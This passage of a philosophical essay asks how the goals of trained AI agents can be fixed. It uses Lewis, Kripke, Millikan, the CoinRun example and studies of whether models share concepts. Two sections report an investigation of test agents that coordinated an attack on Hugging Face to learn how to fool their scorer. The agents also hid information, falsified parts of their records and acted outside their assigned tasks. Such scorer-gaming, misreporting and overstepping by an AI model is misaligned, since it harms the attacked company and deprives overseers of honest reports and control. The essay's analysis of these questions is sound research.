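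Their point applies to goals as well. Suppose an agent in a game seeks out a visual pattern we have no word for. The pattern usually appears near coins but sometimes appears elsewhere. An interpreter will probably say that the agent wants coins and occasionally makes mistakes, because wanting coins makes sense to her and a few mistakes are easy to forgive. In fact the agent makes no mistakes, and her predictions will fail wherever the pattern or the coins appear without the other. MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn that a system may get a misleadingly low score if nobody thinks to measure the thing it pursues. Davidson could insist that a goal no one can interpret is not a goal, but this would not make the agent any safer.

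Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with alien content. One is to find a concept of ours that roughly matches it. "Ouch" and "I am in pain" differ in meaning, since one expresses pain and the other reports it, but a listener who takes one for the other will understand most of what matters. The other way is to adopt the alien concept. We could easily introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever feature makes the system's red light flash, but this would tell us almost nothing, just as calling an agent's goal "whatever it is after" tells us nothing about the goal. To acquire the concept, and not just a word for it, we would have to defer to the system as we defer to experts, and it isn't clear that this works between people and machines.

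They argue that a rule such as "never injure a human being" is useless to a system that has no concept of injury, so we must settle whether AI content is alien before we can even think about alignment. This goes too far, because Langosco and colleagues made their agent much better at getting coins by moving the coin in a few training levels, without first having to establish whether it had the concept of a coin. But such a remedy depends on knowing which situations to include in training, and an alien goal would make those hard to guess.

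### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the motives of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks and had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. METR is a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from another such organization, Redwood Research, took part in the investigation.

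METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, at first assumed the more obvious explanation, that they were trying to steal the answers to their tasks (Cotra 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*).

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. These showed that before the attack, the agents already had a way to work out the answers, so they had little reason to steal them. But the agents believed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer and would fail them for cheating. Because of an oversight, many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. An agent that held these beliefs and wanted a passing score would have good reason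 to find out more about the scorer.

As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents were wrong. An interpreter who tried to make their beliefs as true as possible would have misunderstood the attack. The principle of humanity works better here because it lets us attribute a false belief to the agents when the mistake is understandable. They had drawn the wrong conclusion from a paper they had read about the tests, and their behavior makes sense given that belief.

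Charity about values would not have helped. METR reports that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks, which counts against the charitable reading that they misunderstood what they were allowed to do.

One reader of Cotra's account offers a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This fits much of what happened, and it may not conflict with METR's conclusion, since an agent that is trying to pass could well want to understand the scorer. It fits less well with Cotra's observation that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and that many helped others with no particular benefit to themselves. Perhaps they cared about the group's success, or perhaps they had learned from human writing to go along with what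 teammates ask. These two motives would lead to different behavior if teammates asked for something that would harm the group.

A model's written reasoning can misrepresent what caused its behavior, and agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. But the main inference rests partly on what the agents under study already had and what they kept looking for, as well as on what they wrote about their motives.

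METR had no reason to consider goals that nobody would think of. The messages and records also fit agents that wanted to understand the scorer until the end of July and wanted something different after that. Such agents would be perfectly rational, so rationalization doesn't exclude them, and their goal isn't especially wicked. Lewis later tried to make charity itself exclude such goals, by appealing to natural properties.

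## Naturalness of properties as a limit on goals

A goal that changes at the end of July seems contrived, much as "grue" does, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) argues that the problem is the properties the goal is about. Only some properties are natural, and an interpreter should prefer to attribute thoughts about those.

### Natural and contrived properties

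Lewis uses "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous. In this sense the Eiffel Tower, your left shoe and every undiscovered emerald share a property, because there is a class that contains them and nothing else. Sharing such a property doesn't make things similar, since any two things share infinitely many of them and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are exact duplicates or completely unlike.

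Only a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties matter to what things can cause. Lewis expected fundamental physics to discover the perfectly natural ones, and mass and charge are likely examples. Other properties are natural to some degree, and green is more natural than grue. Being metallic is not perfectly natural, but all metals have properties from one closely related family.

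Lewis leaves open what makes a property natural. Things that share a natural property may literally have a part in common, or it may just be a basic fact that some classes are natural. But he insists that the distinction is objective and doesn't depend on which properties interest us.

Lewis uses naturalness to answer Hilary Putnam's argument that an interpreter who may assign any things at all to a speaker's words can make almost any consistent theory true. The argument works like Davidson's reinterpretation of "Rome". Lewis replies that some things are better candidates for reference than others. He compares a cat named Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of air, dust and carpet that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce has a clear boundary, where the density and chemistry of matter change abruptly, and the chunk doesn't. Philosophers call the idea that words tend to refer to natural things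 and properties *reference magnetism*.

### Long life and Mondays

Lewis thinks the same problem arises for beliefs and desires. Suppose two possible worlds would give Karl exactly the same evidence throughout his life, and he behaves in the same way in both. In the ordinary world, the things he never observes are much like the things he does. In the nasty world, horrible things happen wherever he isn't looking. Here are two interpretations of Karl, with invented numbers:

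| | Ordinary world: probability | Ordinary world: value | Nasty world: probability | Nasty world: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible Karl | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | −20 |
| Perverse Karl | 0.1 | −20 | 0.9 | 10 |

The second row swaps the two worlds' pairs of numbers. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 in both rows, and no evidence Karl could receive distinguishes the two worlds, so both interpretations fit everything he would ever do. But perverse Karl is almost certain, and glad, that horrors go on behind his back.

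To exclude such interpretations, Lewis relies on charity, which he now takes to favor natural properties. Charity leads us to interpret people as tending to believe that things are green rather than grue. It also leads us to attribute to them a basic desire for a long life, rather than a contrived desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. A woman who knows she was born on a Tuesday would look both ways before crossing the road with either desire.

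Lewis treats addition and quus in the same way. Quus is "worse by a disjunction", since it has one rule for small numbers and another for large ones. Ruth could still intend to follow quus. If she decided to tease philosophers by answering 5 from tomorrow on, that decision would count in its favor. Kripke's skeptic argues that Ruth means nothing definite because nothing in her mind points to addition. Lewis replies that addition needs no such support and "can win by default" if nothing about her favors either function.

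Lewis thinks naturalness is part of what makes something the content of a desire. He doesn't mean this as a discovery about human psychology, or as a guess that we make about people without evidence. If he is right, it is false, and not merely improbable, that the woman has the Monday desire, unless something about her positively supports it.

### The three CoinRun goals

The dated goal, which switches from the coin to the wall, is also less natural because it adds a disjunction. If it fits the agent no better than "get the coin", Lewis's principle rules it out. The principle would allow the dated goal if the evidence favored it. For example, if the game screen had shown the date, and the researchers had rewarded the agent for coins before June and for walls afterwards, the dated goal would probably be the right one to attribute.

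But an engineer can't use this principle to predict whether the agent will change. If the agent is going to abandon coins in June, it already has a disposition to do so, and "get the coin" doesn't fit that disposition. Lewis assumes that we know all of Karl's dispositions, whereas the engineer has seen only part of the agent's policy. Naturalness can help her only if it is evidence about which policies training produces. Lewis's claim about what desires are could be true even if naturalness isn't evidence of that kind.

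Naturalness doesn't help much in deciding whether the agent wants the coin or the right-hand end. The position farthest to the right may have a shorter definition than a coin, but that would be a strange reason to say that the agent wants to be there. In an example from *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz, 2006), Mary orders mushroom soup. We could say that she wants a saucer of mud and thinks she will get one by ordering soup. Mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup, so we need another reason to reject this interpretation, and the obvious one is that people don't want saucers of mud. We have no comparable knowledge of what agents trained on CoinRun want.

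Naturalness can limit what an attitude is about, but it doesn't determine whether the attitude is love or hate. So it doesn't rule out an agent that hates the right-hand end and is very bad at avoiding it, either, because that agent's attitude concerns the same property as that of an agent that wants to be there. Hopeful Karl and gloomy Karl also have attitudes to the same rain.

### What Lewis thought naturalness does

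Many philosophers credit Lewis with the view that naturalness directly affects what words mean, as a factor separate from how people use them. Schwarz argues that Lewis never held this view. On his reading, Lewis explains language by the conventions of a community, and explains those conventions by what its members believe and intend. Naturalness helps to settle the meaning of sentences that are too long for anyone to use, and it excludes some bizarre thoughts, such as Mary wanting a soup that turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is looking. Nothing she ever sees would show her that she hadn't received such a soup.

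Schwarz thinks charity may be enough to exclude this desire, since everyone knows that people don't want such soup. He also doubts that, on the common-sense view, fundamental physics ultimately determines what people want.

Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, gives naturalness a larger role, but treats the preference for natural meanings as a case of the preference for simple theories. In 1975, Lewis held that the correct account of a language's grammar is the best one by our usual standards, which include simplicity, but he worried that these standards weren't objective. Natural properties later gave him an objective measure of simplicity, the length of a theory written in a language whose basic predicates stand for perfectly natural properties. By this measure, a theory on which "green" means green should be simpler than one on which it means grue.

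Schwarz lists the philosopher Theodore Sider among those who credit Lewis with the direct view, but in *Dasgupta's Detonation* (Sider, 2022), Sider endorses Williams's point that reference magnetism follows from a widely accepted idea of what makes a theory good. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the word "magnetism" suggests.

Whether this limit applies to machines depends on where it comes from. If naturalness limits the content of any thought, it counts against attributing a dated goal to a machine as much as to a person. If charity excludes such goals only through many particular judgments about what people want, nothing follows about machines. If the limit comes from simplicity, it applies to machines too, but so does Armstrong and Mindermann's result that one of the simplest accounts of an agent's policy gives the agent no goal at all. Measuring simplicity in terms of natural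 properties doesn't avoid this result, because a reward of zero everywhere is also simple in those terms.

### Coins and fundamental physics

Lewis suggested that properties with shorter definitions in perfectly natural terms are more natural. As Williams complains, nobody has any idea how to define shoes, string or sealing wax in terms of microphysics. The coin in CoinRun seems even harder to define this way, because it can be a patch of light on one computer and a set of numbers in the memory of another.

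Lewis could reply that we can compare two goals without their full definitions. The dated goal involves a coin, a wall and a date, so its definition is presumably longer than that of "get the coin". This seems right, but it works only when one goal is defined in terms of the other. It doesn't help us compare coins with an unnamed visual pattern that usually appears near them and that the agent may be following instead.

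We have to choose a language before we can judge simplicity, because any theory is simple in some language. Let F be the property of being in a world where all of Newton's physics is true. Then "Something is F" states Newton's physics in three words. But judging simplicity in the language of microphysics gives strange results outside physics. In *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, Williams (2010) asks whether general relativity is really simpler than the straightforward equations of population ecology just because the ecological equations would be longer in microphysical terms.

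Williams considers three ways to repair the proposal. One is to say that chemistry, biology and other sciences have perfectly natural properties of their own. He is reluctant to revise our whole picture of the world for the sake of a theory of language, and these properties wouldn't provide a definition of coins anyway.

Another is to treat "more natural than" as a basic relation that needs no definition. But an interpreter has to rank whole interpretations, each of which assigns properties to many words. Suppose that interpretations A, B and C assign different properties to "rock", "tree" and "human", and that their order from most to least natural is

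- A, B, C for "rock";
- B, C, A for "tree";
- C, A, B for "human".

Interpretation A then ranks above B on two of the three words, B ranks above C on two, and C ranks above A on two, so the rankings for single words don't determine which interpretation is best. Goals that involve several properties would raise the same difficulty.

The last repair replaces microphysics with an ordinary language such as English. Williams calls this standard *parochial*. An interpretation is better, other things being equal, if the properties it assigns are easy to express in English. But choosing English over French is arbitrary, and so is choosing the English of 2000 over that of 1900, though the choice affects whether sporks get a short definition. And if a community has a color word that covers slightly bluer shades than "green", the best interpretation under this standard might be that the word means green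 and the community often misapplies it.

Williams thinks a refined version is credible. It would leave out words about meaning and belief, to avoid circularity, and add terms for things like neighboring shades. He also suggests the choice of standard may be partly a convention, like the side of the road we drive on. If speakers lived in a world so alien that English had no words for what is there, he would say their words have something analogous to reference.

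If we apply a parochial standard to goals, an AI system's goal will count as contrived whenever we can't easily express it. This standard may fairly describe how people use the word "goal", but it will help an engineer predict what a system does next only if the system's concepts resemble hers.

### Why naturalness should matter

Shamik Dasgupta raises a more basic problem, which Sider explains and then answers. Even if we agree on which properties are natural, we can define *shmatural* properties, which stand to natural properties as grue stands to green. We can also define *shmeference*, a relation like reference except that it favors shmatural properties. The word "green" then refers to green and shmefers to grue. The problem is to explain why we should care about reference more than shmeference.

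The same question arises for goals. An agent might have the goal of getting coins and the "shgoal" of getting coins until a certain date. Saying that goals by their nature concern natural properties doesn't answer the question, since shgoals by their nature concern shmatural ones. Dasgupta agrees that we should theorize in terms of natural properties, but he is willing to explain this by facts about human beings. Goodman, for example, said that we should make predictions with "green" rather than "grue" because people have long done so. Dasgupta argues that someone who thinks the value of naturalness is objective can't give this kind of explanation and has no other.

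Sider answers with an account of objectivity, on which a claim fails to be objective only if its truth would change under some other meaning that does the same job and is just as natural. Whether an appletini is a martini doesn't seem objective, because we could easily have used "martini" more strictly and the word would have served the same purpose. Now suppose Mars has exactly one lithium atom, and let *lithium-minus* be lithium with that atom left out. "There is lithium on Mars" is true, but it would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus. That doesn't make the presence of lithium on Mars up to us, and Sider's explanation is that lithium-minus is far less natural than lithium. The claim that scientists ought to look for laws in natural terms is likewise objective on this account, because the rival meanings of "ought" that would make it false are much less natural.

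Sider's defense of naturalness itself appeals to naturalness. He admits that it may not convince Dasgupta, and says he wants only to show how someone who already believes in natural properties can reasonably resist Dasgupta's argument. That is a fair aim in philosophy, but an engineer who wonders whether to plan for the goal or the shgoal needs a reason that doesn't already assume natural properties.

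She may get more from Sider's sketch of why scientists should look for such laws, which is that many simple generalizations about natural properties are true in our world. Similarly, it would be reasonable to expect trained systems to have natural goals if training usually produces systems that continue in natural ways. Whether it does depends on how machines learn.

### Whether learners share concepts

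According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, different learners that study the same world tend to form the same concepts. If so, a network trained on human text should have few concepts like grue, and we may be able to describe its goals in our own terms.

*Natural Latents* (2025) shows that certain conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent can translate another's concepts. These conditions concern *latents*, variables that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Suppose two people each see 500 rolls of the same loaded die. The die's bias accounts for everything the two sets of rolls have in common, and each person can estimate it well from her own set. A latent with both these features is natural, at least approximately. The paper also argues, less formally, that learners with limited capacity will often come to use natural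 latents.

Most of the experiments test a related claim, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence of convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models converge on.

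Other researchers think that some of this convergence comes from the way people measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) used random shuffling to estimate how similar two models would look by chance, and corrected for it. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes the results, bigger models had scored higher partly because of their size and partly because researchers had combined comparisons across many layers. After the correction, the models' overall arrangements of their inputs no longer became much more alike with size. Larger models were still more alike in which inputs they placed closest to a given input, but not in how close they placed them. For example, two large models might both place pictures of a dog and a fox closest to a picture of a wolf, but at different distances.

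The question is still open. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that the correction can remove the overall trend if researchers apply it to the best score across all layers.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 and 0.612 respectively on a common measure of similarity. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. It also finds that this similarity is concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer. This is discouraging for attempts to infer goals, because two systems could perceive a situation in the same way and respond differently.

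Which concepts a model groups together also depends on the type of model. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models. Three of them reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, such as "doctor" and "hospital". Only one reliably grouped synonyms that look different, such as "doctor" and "physician". According to the paper, this suggests that most of these models agree because they learned from texts in which the same words occur together.

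These results support a modest version of the hypothesis, that large models increasingly represent the same things as similar. They are much weaker evidence that the models represent the world's natural properties. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence can't show this without some criterion for what a representation is about. Without one, we face what philosophers call the disjunction problem. A state that responds to cats and to some small dogs at dusk may represent cats, in which case its responses to dogs are errors, or it may represent cats-or-small-dogs-at-dusk, in which case they are correct.

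Similarly, a hundred agents trained on the original CoinRun levels might all develop the same internal quantity, but their agreement wouldn't show whether it represents the coin or the end of the level.

### A symmetry that determines the answer

A precise condition can sometimes rule out quus-like functions, as naturalness does for David Lewis. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Owen Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) begins with quus and then considers functions that turn one list into another. Suppose a function turns [2, 3] into [3, 2]. We expect it to reverse longer lists too, turning [2, 4, 3] into [3, 4, 2]. But a quus-like function could reverse lists of two items and leave longer ones unchanged.

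They describe two symmetries that a function f might have:

- *Map equivariance*: if we replace each item by another according to some rule, such as "add 1", it makes no difference whether we do so before or after applying f.
- *Filter equivariance*: if we remove every item of some kind, such as all the even numbers, it makes no difference whether we do so before or after applying f.

If f has both symmetries, the single example [2, 3] → [3, 2] determines what it does to every list. By map equivariance, f reverses every list of two different items. To find f([2, 4, 3]), we remove one item at a time:

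1. Without the 4, the list is [2, 3], which becomes [3, 2]. So 3 comes before 2 in the answer.
2. Without the 3, the list is [2, 4], which becomes [4, 2]. So 4 comes before 2.
3. Without the 2, the list is [4, 3], which becomes [3, 4]. So 3 comes before 4.

The only possible answer is [3, 4, 2]. The quus-like function leaves [2, 4, 3] unchanged, and removing the 4 from the result gives [2, 3] instead of [3, 2], so the function isn't filter equivariant. Of the functions that turn every one-item list into a one-item list, only two have both symmetries. One reverses every list and the other changes nothing.

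Sorting numbers into order is filter equivariant but not map equivariant, because it depends on the size of the items. One example is no longer enough. To work out what a filter equivariant function does to a long list, we need to know what it does to each shorter list made by keeping only two of the list's different values. For [3, 2, 1, 2], the shorter lists are [2, 1, 2], [3, 2, 2] and [3, 1]. If the function turns these into [1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3] and [1, 3], it must turn the full list into [1, 2, 2, 3].

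This is more exact than David Lewis's appeal to naturalness, but it doesn't refute the skeptic, as Owen Lewis and colleagues admit. He can ask why we should expect the symmetry to hold for long lists when we have checked it only on short ones. Some sensible functions also lack the symmetry, such as the one that repeats the first item once, the second twice and so on, turning [3, 7, 5] into [3, 7, 7, 5, 5, 5]. Anyone who assumed filter equivariance would get that function wrong. The researchers leave using these symmetries in neural networks to later work.

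We could place similar conditions on goals. If we require that a goal stay the same when every date shifts by a year, we exclude the dated goal exactly, without a theory of natural properties. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" both meet this condition. To separate them, we could also require that the goal stay the same when we flip a level from left to right, which excludes only "reach the right-hand end". But "reach the end farthest from the start" meets both conditions and fits everything the agent did in training.

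It is also unclear why an agent's goal should have these symmetries. The designers of CoinRun would presumably have liked their agent to treat flipped levels the same as the originals, and they could have trained it on some flipped levels, but that doesn't make the symmetry part of the existing agent's goal.

### Biases in the learner

Every learner has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to extend its training data in some ways more readily than others. This bias presumably explains why training on CoinRun produced agents that run to the right rather than agents with a dated goal. But it isn't obvious that the bias is part of the agent's goal rather than just one of its causes.

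Lewis's limit doesn't depend on the learner's bias. He says the limit concerns the content of a thought, not the thinker, and a learner's bias is a fact about the thinker. If most networks turned out to prefer concepts like grue, he could keep his principle by saying that the networks' inner states and dispositions provide positive support for contrived goals, as Ruth's decision to tease philosophers would support quus.

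For an engineer, the bias is mainly evidence about the untested part of a policy. She can train a hundred agents in the same way, move the coin and test ninety-nine of them. If they all still run to the right, she has good reason to expect the same of the hundredth. She doesn't have to decide which properties are natural to do this. But the test won't reveal a change that all hundred agents would make at a date she can't simulate.

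Once training has ended, the bias seems to be only a cause of the goal rather than part of it. If someone set a network's weights at random and happened to produce an exact copy of the CoinRun agent, the copy would have the same policy and internal workings, although no learning process had shaped it. If the original's bias were part of its goal, the two agents could have different goals despite being identical. Anyone who accepts this must think that a system's goal depends partly on its history.

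The case is different if the bias is still present in the system. Engineers can build a network that must treat flipped levels alike whatever its weights are, and the bias is then part of how the network works now. A system may also keep learning after its release. Lewis holds that an interpretation should attribute inductive biases to a person, because they determine what he would come to believe after any given evidence. Similarly, the bias of a system that keeps learning helps determine what it would come to pursue if the coins disappeared.

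## Shared practice and training history as standards of correctness

The CoinRun agent and its chance copy would differ only in their past and in how people had treated them. Two answers to Kripke's skeptic treat such facts as central.

### Kripke's skeptical solution

Kripke concedes that no fact about Ruth makes it true that she meant addition, and then asks when other people are entitled to say that she did. Roughly, her answers must agree with theirs in enough cases, especially easy ones, and her mistakes must not be bizarre. If she answers 115 to 68 + 57, she has apparently used the same method as everyone else and slipped, whereas an answer of 5 would be bizarre. Kripke calls this a *skeptical solution* because it accepts the skeptic's premise but rejects the conclusion that we should stop talking about meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why such talk might still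 be useful. Someone who wants five apples is better off with a grocer who counts as she does than with one whose counting is quus-like.

Kripke's objections to dispositional theories also apply to the theory that the right answer to a sum is the one nearly everyone would give. A community is finite, and some numbers are too long for all its members to add even if they work together, so a quus-like function that differs from addition only beyond that limit would fit everything they are disposed to say. Whole communities also make mistakes. Suppose that everyone in Smith's village forgets to carry. They all say that 19 + 19 is 28, and they correct a visitor who says 38. If agreement made answers correct, the visitor would be wrong, even though 19 + 19 is 38.

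Kripke rejected that theory. He held that agreement entitles people to say that someone means addition, but doesn't make 125 the sum of 68 and 57. This avoids both objections but creates another problem. Outsiders who carry can say that the village is wrong, but if everyone on earth forgot to carry, nobody would be entitled to say that they were wrong, and Kripke has rejected the facts about meaning that might have made them wrong anyway.

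The solution also relies on a rule of its own, that we say someone means addition only if her answers agree with ours. The skeptic can ask what makes this our rule, rather than one that requires agreement until next year and disagreement afterwards. If nothing does, the solution has no definite content, and if some fact about us does, the skeptic was wrong to claim that there are no such facts. This seems to be the most serious objection to the solution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents several versions of it.

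Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, adds that differing from other people is only one way of going wrong. A chess player may break the rules, or follow them and lose. Learning the rules better helps only with the first problem. In jackstraws, a player has to pick up one straw without moving the others, and whether she succeeds doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. Millikan thinks that saying something false or failing to get what one wants is like losing such a game.

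### Correcting a machine

People regularly correct AI systems, as when raters mark one answer as better than another or users complain. These corrections set a standard for a system's behavior. If a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan after its trainers have penalized flattery, it has done something wrong by their standard, whatever is going on inside it.

It doesn't follow that the chatbot aims to meet that standard. A dog scolded for lying on the sofa may stop, or may lie there only when its owners are out. The rule of the house is the same in both cases. By a test like Kripke's, the owners are entitled to say in either case that the dog has learned to stay off the sofa, as long as they don't catch it there again.

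Kripke allowed us to say that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, follows rules, as long as he passes the tests we apply to one another. We could say the same of a program that adds. But Kripke used these tests to explain when we are justified in saying that someone means something, and an engineer who asks about a system's goal usually wants to know what it will do when nobody is there to correct it.

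Some philosophers think AI developers should learn more from Wittgenstein. They argue that people understand orders in similar ways largely because they share training, social groups and a culture. No list of further instructions could replace this shared background, because each instruction would also need interpreting. A developer should therefore show a system how many different people carry out an order in many different settings, or tell it whether it did well without explaining why, since an explanation would be more words to interpret. These philosophers set aside the question of what the system values and ask only that its performance match what people expect.

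This is reasonable advice about training, but following it only adds more examples, and many goals will still fit them. Its defenders also admit that it fails in situations that are new to everyone, where there is no established practice for the system to match. A machine with real power over people would be in such a situation.

### Millikan's hoverflies

Millikan thinks she can give the skeptic the fact he asked for. On her account, to mean to follow a rule is to have the purpose of following it, and a mistake is a failure to achieve that purpose. If every purpose were a sentence in the mind, each sentence would need interpreting and the regress would begin again, so there must be some purposes that nobody has expressed, even silently. She models these on the purposes of bodily organs. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with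 hearts survived and passed them on.

Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He doesn't fly straight at a female, because by the time he arrived she would have moved on. He turns away from her and accelerates along a line that will meet hers. According to the biologists Collett and Land, he follows this rule:

turn = angle of her image on his retina − 1/10 of the image's angular velocity ± 180°.

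If the image is 60° off center and moving at 100° per second, this gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130°. The fly almost certainly doesn't calculate this. But males whose nervous systems produced such turns caught females and had offspring, which is why today's males have the same mechanism.

Now suppose that no female has ever approached at an angle that made her image move at between 500° and 510° per second. Then a *quoverfly rule*, under which the male stays where he is at those speeds but otherwise follows the same rule, fits every past successful chase. Millikan denies that it is the fly's rule, because the exception plays no part in explaining the successes. Similarly, we can explain why a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm by citing the lining, without mentioning the color.

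If every living hoverfly had a blind spot for those speeds, they would all stay put, and the quoverfly rule would fit their dispositions. Millikan thinks their purpose would still be to turn, and that they would be failing at it, because staying put never helped a male to reproduce. Likewise, a blind male has the purpose of turning correctly although he has no disposition to do so. Millikan can therefore distinguish what a creature does from what it is supposed to do, which the simple dispositional theory could not.

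She admits that her answer assumes a real distinction between natural properties and grue-like ones. Without that distinction, someone could claim that the quoverfly rule is the plain one and that the ordinary rule contains the exception. She also doesn't try to show that Ruth could find a justification for answering 125 by looking into her own mind, so her answer won't satisfy anyone who thinks Kripke was asking for that.

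Humans did not evolve a mechanism for long addition, so Millikan's account needs purposes that creatures acquire by learning. A rat that falls ill after eating something will then avoid that taste. If it eats soap and gets sick, it acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before and even if an infection caused the illness. A circus poodle riding a bicycle does something none of its ancestors did, but it uses learning abilities that helped them get food. Millikan thinks that Ruth acquired the purpose of adding in a similar way, through her schooling and very general human ways of forming concepts. Millikan leaves it to psychologists to explain how. This is a large gap, because the skeptic wanted to know why those ways of forming concepts lead from Ruth's lessons to plus and not to quus.

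### Training as a kind of selection

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the training of language models is enough like evolution to satisfy theories of this type. Reinforcement learning may be closer to what happens to the rat, since it changes one network repeatedly rather than breeding from a population. David Papineau's theory of desire covers both cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, his theory holds that a desire is for whatever effect natural selection or past reward favored it for producing. Applied to AI, this would mean that a system's goal is whatever its behavior was reinforced for achieving.

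On this account, the CoinRun agent doesn't have the dated goal. The date played no part in earning any reward, so it isn't part of the explanation, just as the red of the coat isn't. This is a clear answer to a question that a complete record of the agent's play in training couldn't settle. But it shouldn't reassure an engineer, because an agent whose purpose is to get coins could still be disposed to abandon them in June, just as hoverflies with a blind spot stay put even when their purpose is clear.

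### The frog and the kimu

A history of selection can also fail to settle which of two ordinary purposes a behavior has. Frogs flick out their tongues at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are usually food, but they will also snap at a small black pellet that an experimenter rolls past them. Their history of selection fits both the purpose of catching food and the purpose of catching small, dark, moving things.

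Millikan thinks the signal in the frog's brain means that frog food is present, because the tongue-flicking mechanism spread by feeding frogs, so a frog that flicks its tongue at an inedible pellet is wrong. Karen Neander, another philosopher who bases content on natural selection, thinks the signal means something small, dark and moving. Selection can favor a visual system only for responses it makes, and a frog's visual system doesn't respond to nutritional value. On her view, the frog is right about the pellet, but a brain-damaged frog that tries to catch its own legs is wrong about them.

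Millikan and Neander agree about what happened to the frog's ancestors but interpret the frog's signal differently. *How Frogs See the World* proposes to choose between such theories by asking which reading of the signal fits the best scientific explanation of the animal's behavior, and it decides against Millikan. This may be the right test, but it uses facts about how frogs work now, when history alone was supposed to settle what the signal means. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to solve the problem.

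According to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, most replies rely on some version of a distinction drawn by the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober. Suppose a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls are green. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small ones, because their size gets them through. The paper argues that people have misused this distinction. It doesn't help much with the frog, because both properties of the prey had a causal role. Being small, dark and moving set off the frog's tongue, and being food kept the frog alive.

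In CoinRun the distinction seems to give a definite answer. In training, the agent always reached the coin and the right-hand end together, but the program gave points only for the coin. So there was selection for getting the coin, but only selection of running to the right. The agent's goal would then be the coin, and it would have made a mistake each time it ran past one.

Neander's reasoning favors the opposite answer, because training can strengthen only the responses a network makes. If the agent never responded to coins as such, training can't have selected it for doing so.

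Paul Pietroski imagines color-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some of them detect red, which they enjoy so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, these kimu want to be where there are no snorf rather than to see red, although they may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one. Pietroski objects that they would eagerly run into a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there.

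Millikan accepts this consequence. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. Even if she is right, anyone predicting where the kimu will go next would do better to assume that they want to see something red. For the same reason, an engineer would do better to assume that the CoinRun agent wants to go right.

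Millikan could reply that the agent has both purposes, going right as a means and getting the coin as an end. She similarly distinguishes a male hoverfly's rule about turning from the further rule it serves, which is to catch any female he sees. A male that chases a bird follows the turning rule but fails at the further one. This reply is consistent, but we normally expect someone who wants a coin to change direction when she sees that it has moved. The agent doesn't, so calling the coin its end seems to describe what training rewarded rather than how the agent chooses.

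Defining a system's goal as whatever training rewarded also has much the same drawback as defining it by the designers' intentions, because it rules out goal misgeneralization. Under this definition, a system can still have a goal its designers never intended, but only if they rewarded the wrong thing.

### Two recent cases

METR concluded from what the agents wrote and did that the ones behind the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how to fool the scorer. Would their training history have settled what they were trying to do?

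Suppose the agents' training had rewarded them whenever an automatic scorer passed their work. Their behavior would then have been reinforced for achieving a passing score, and the attack would be a new means to that end, like the poodle's bicycle. But in most training tasks, the agents would presumably have passed by solving the problem. One could say that training rewarded them for solving problems and used the score to detect this, or that it rewarded them for the score and that solving problems was the usual way to get it. Papineau's theory of desire faces the same difficulty. A desire for food leads to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients, and eventually to more offspring, and selection favored the desire because it produced all of these effects. He proposes to count only the most immediate effect that a functional analysis of the creature treats as a single unit, but critics doubt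 that this always yields one answer.

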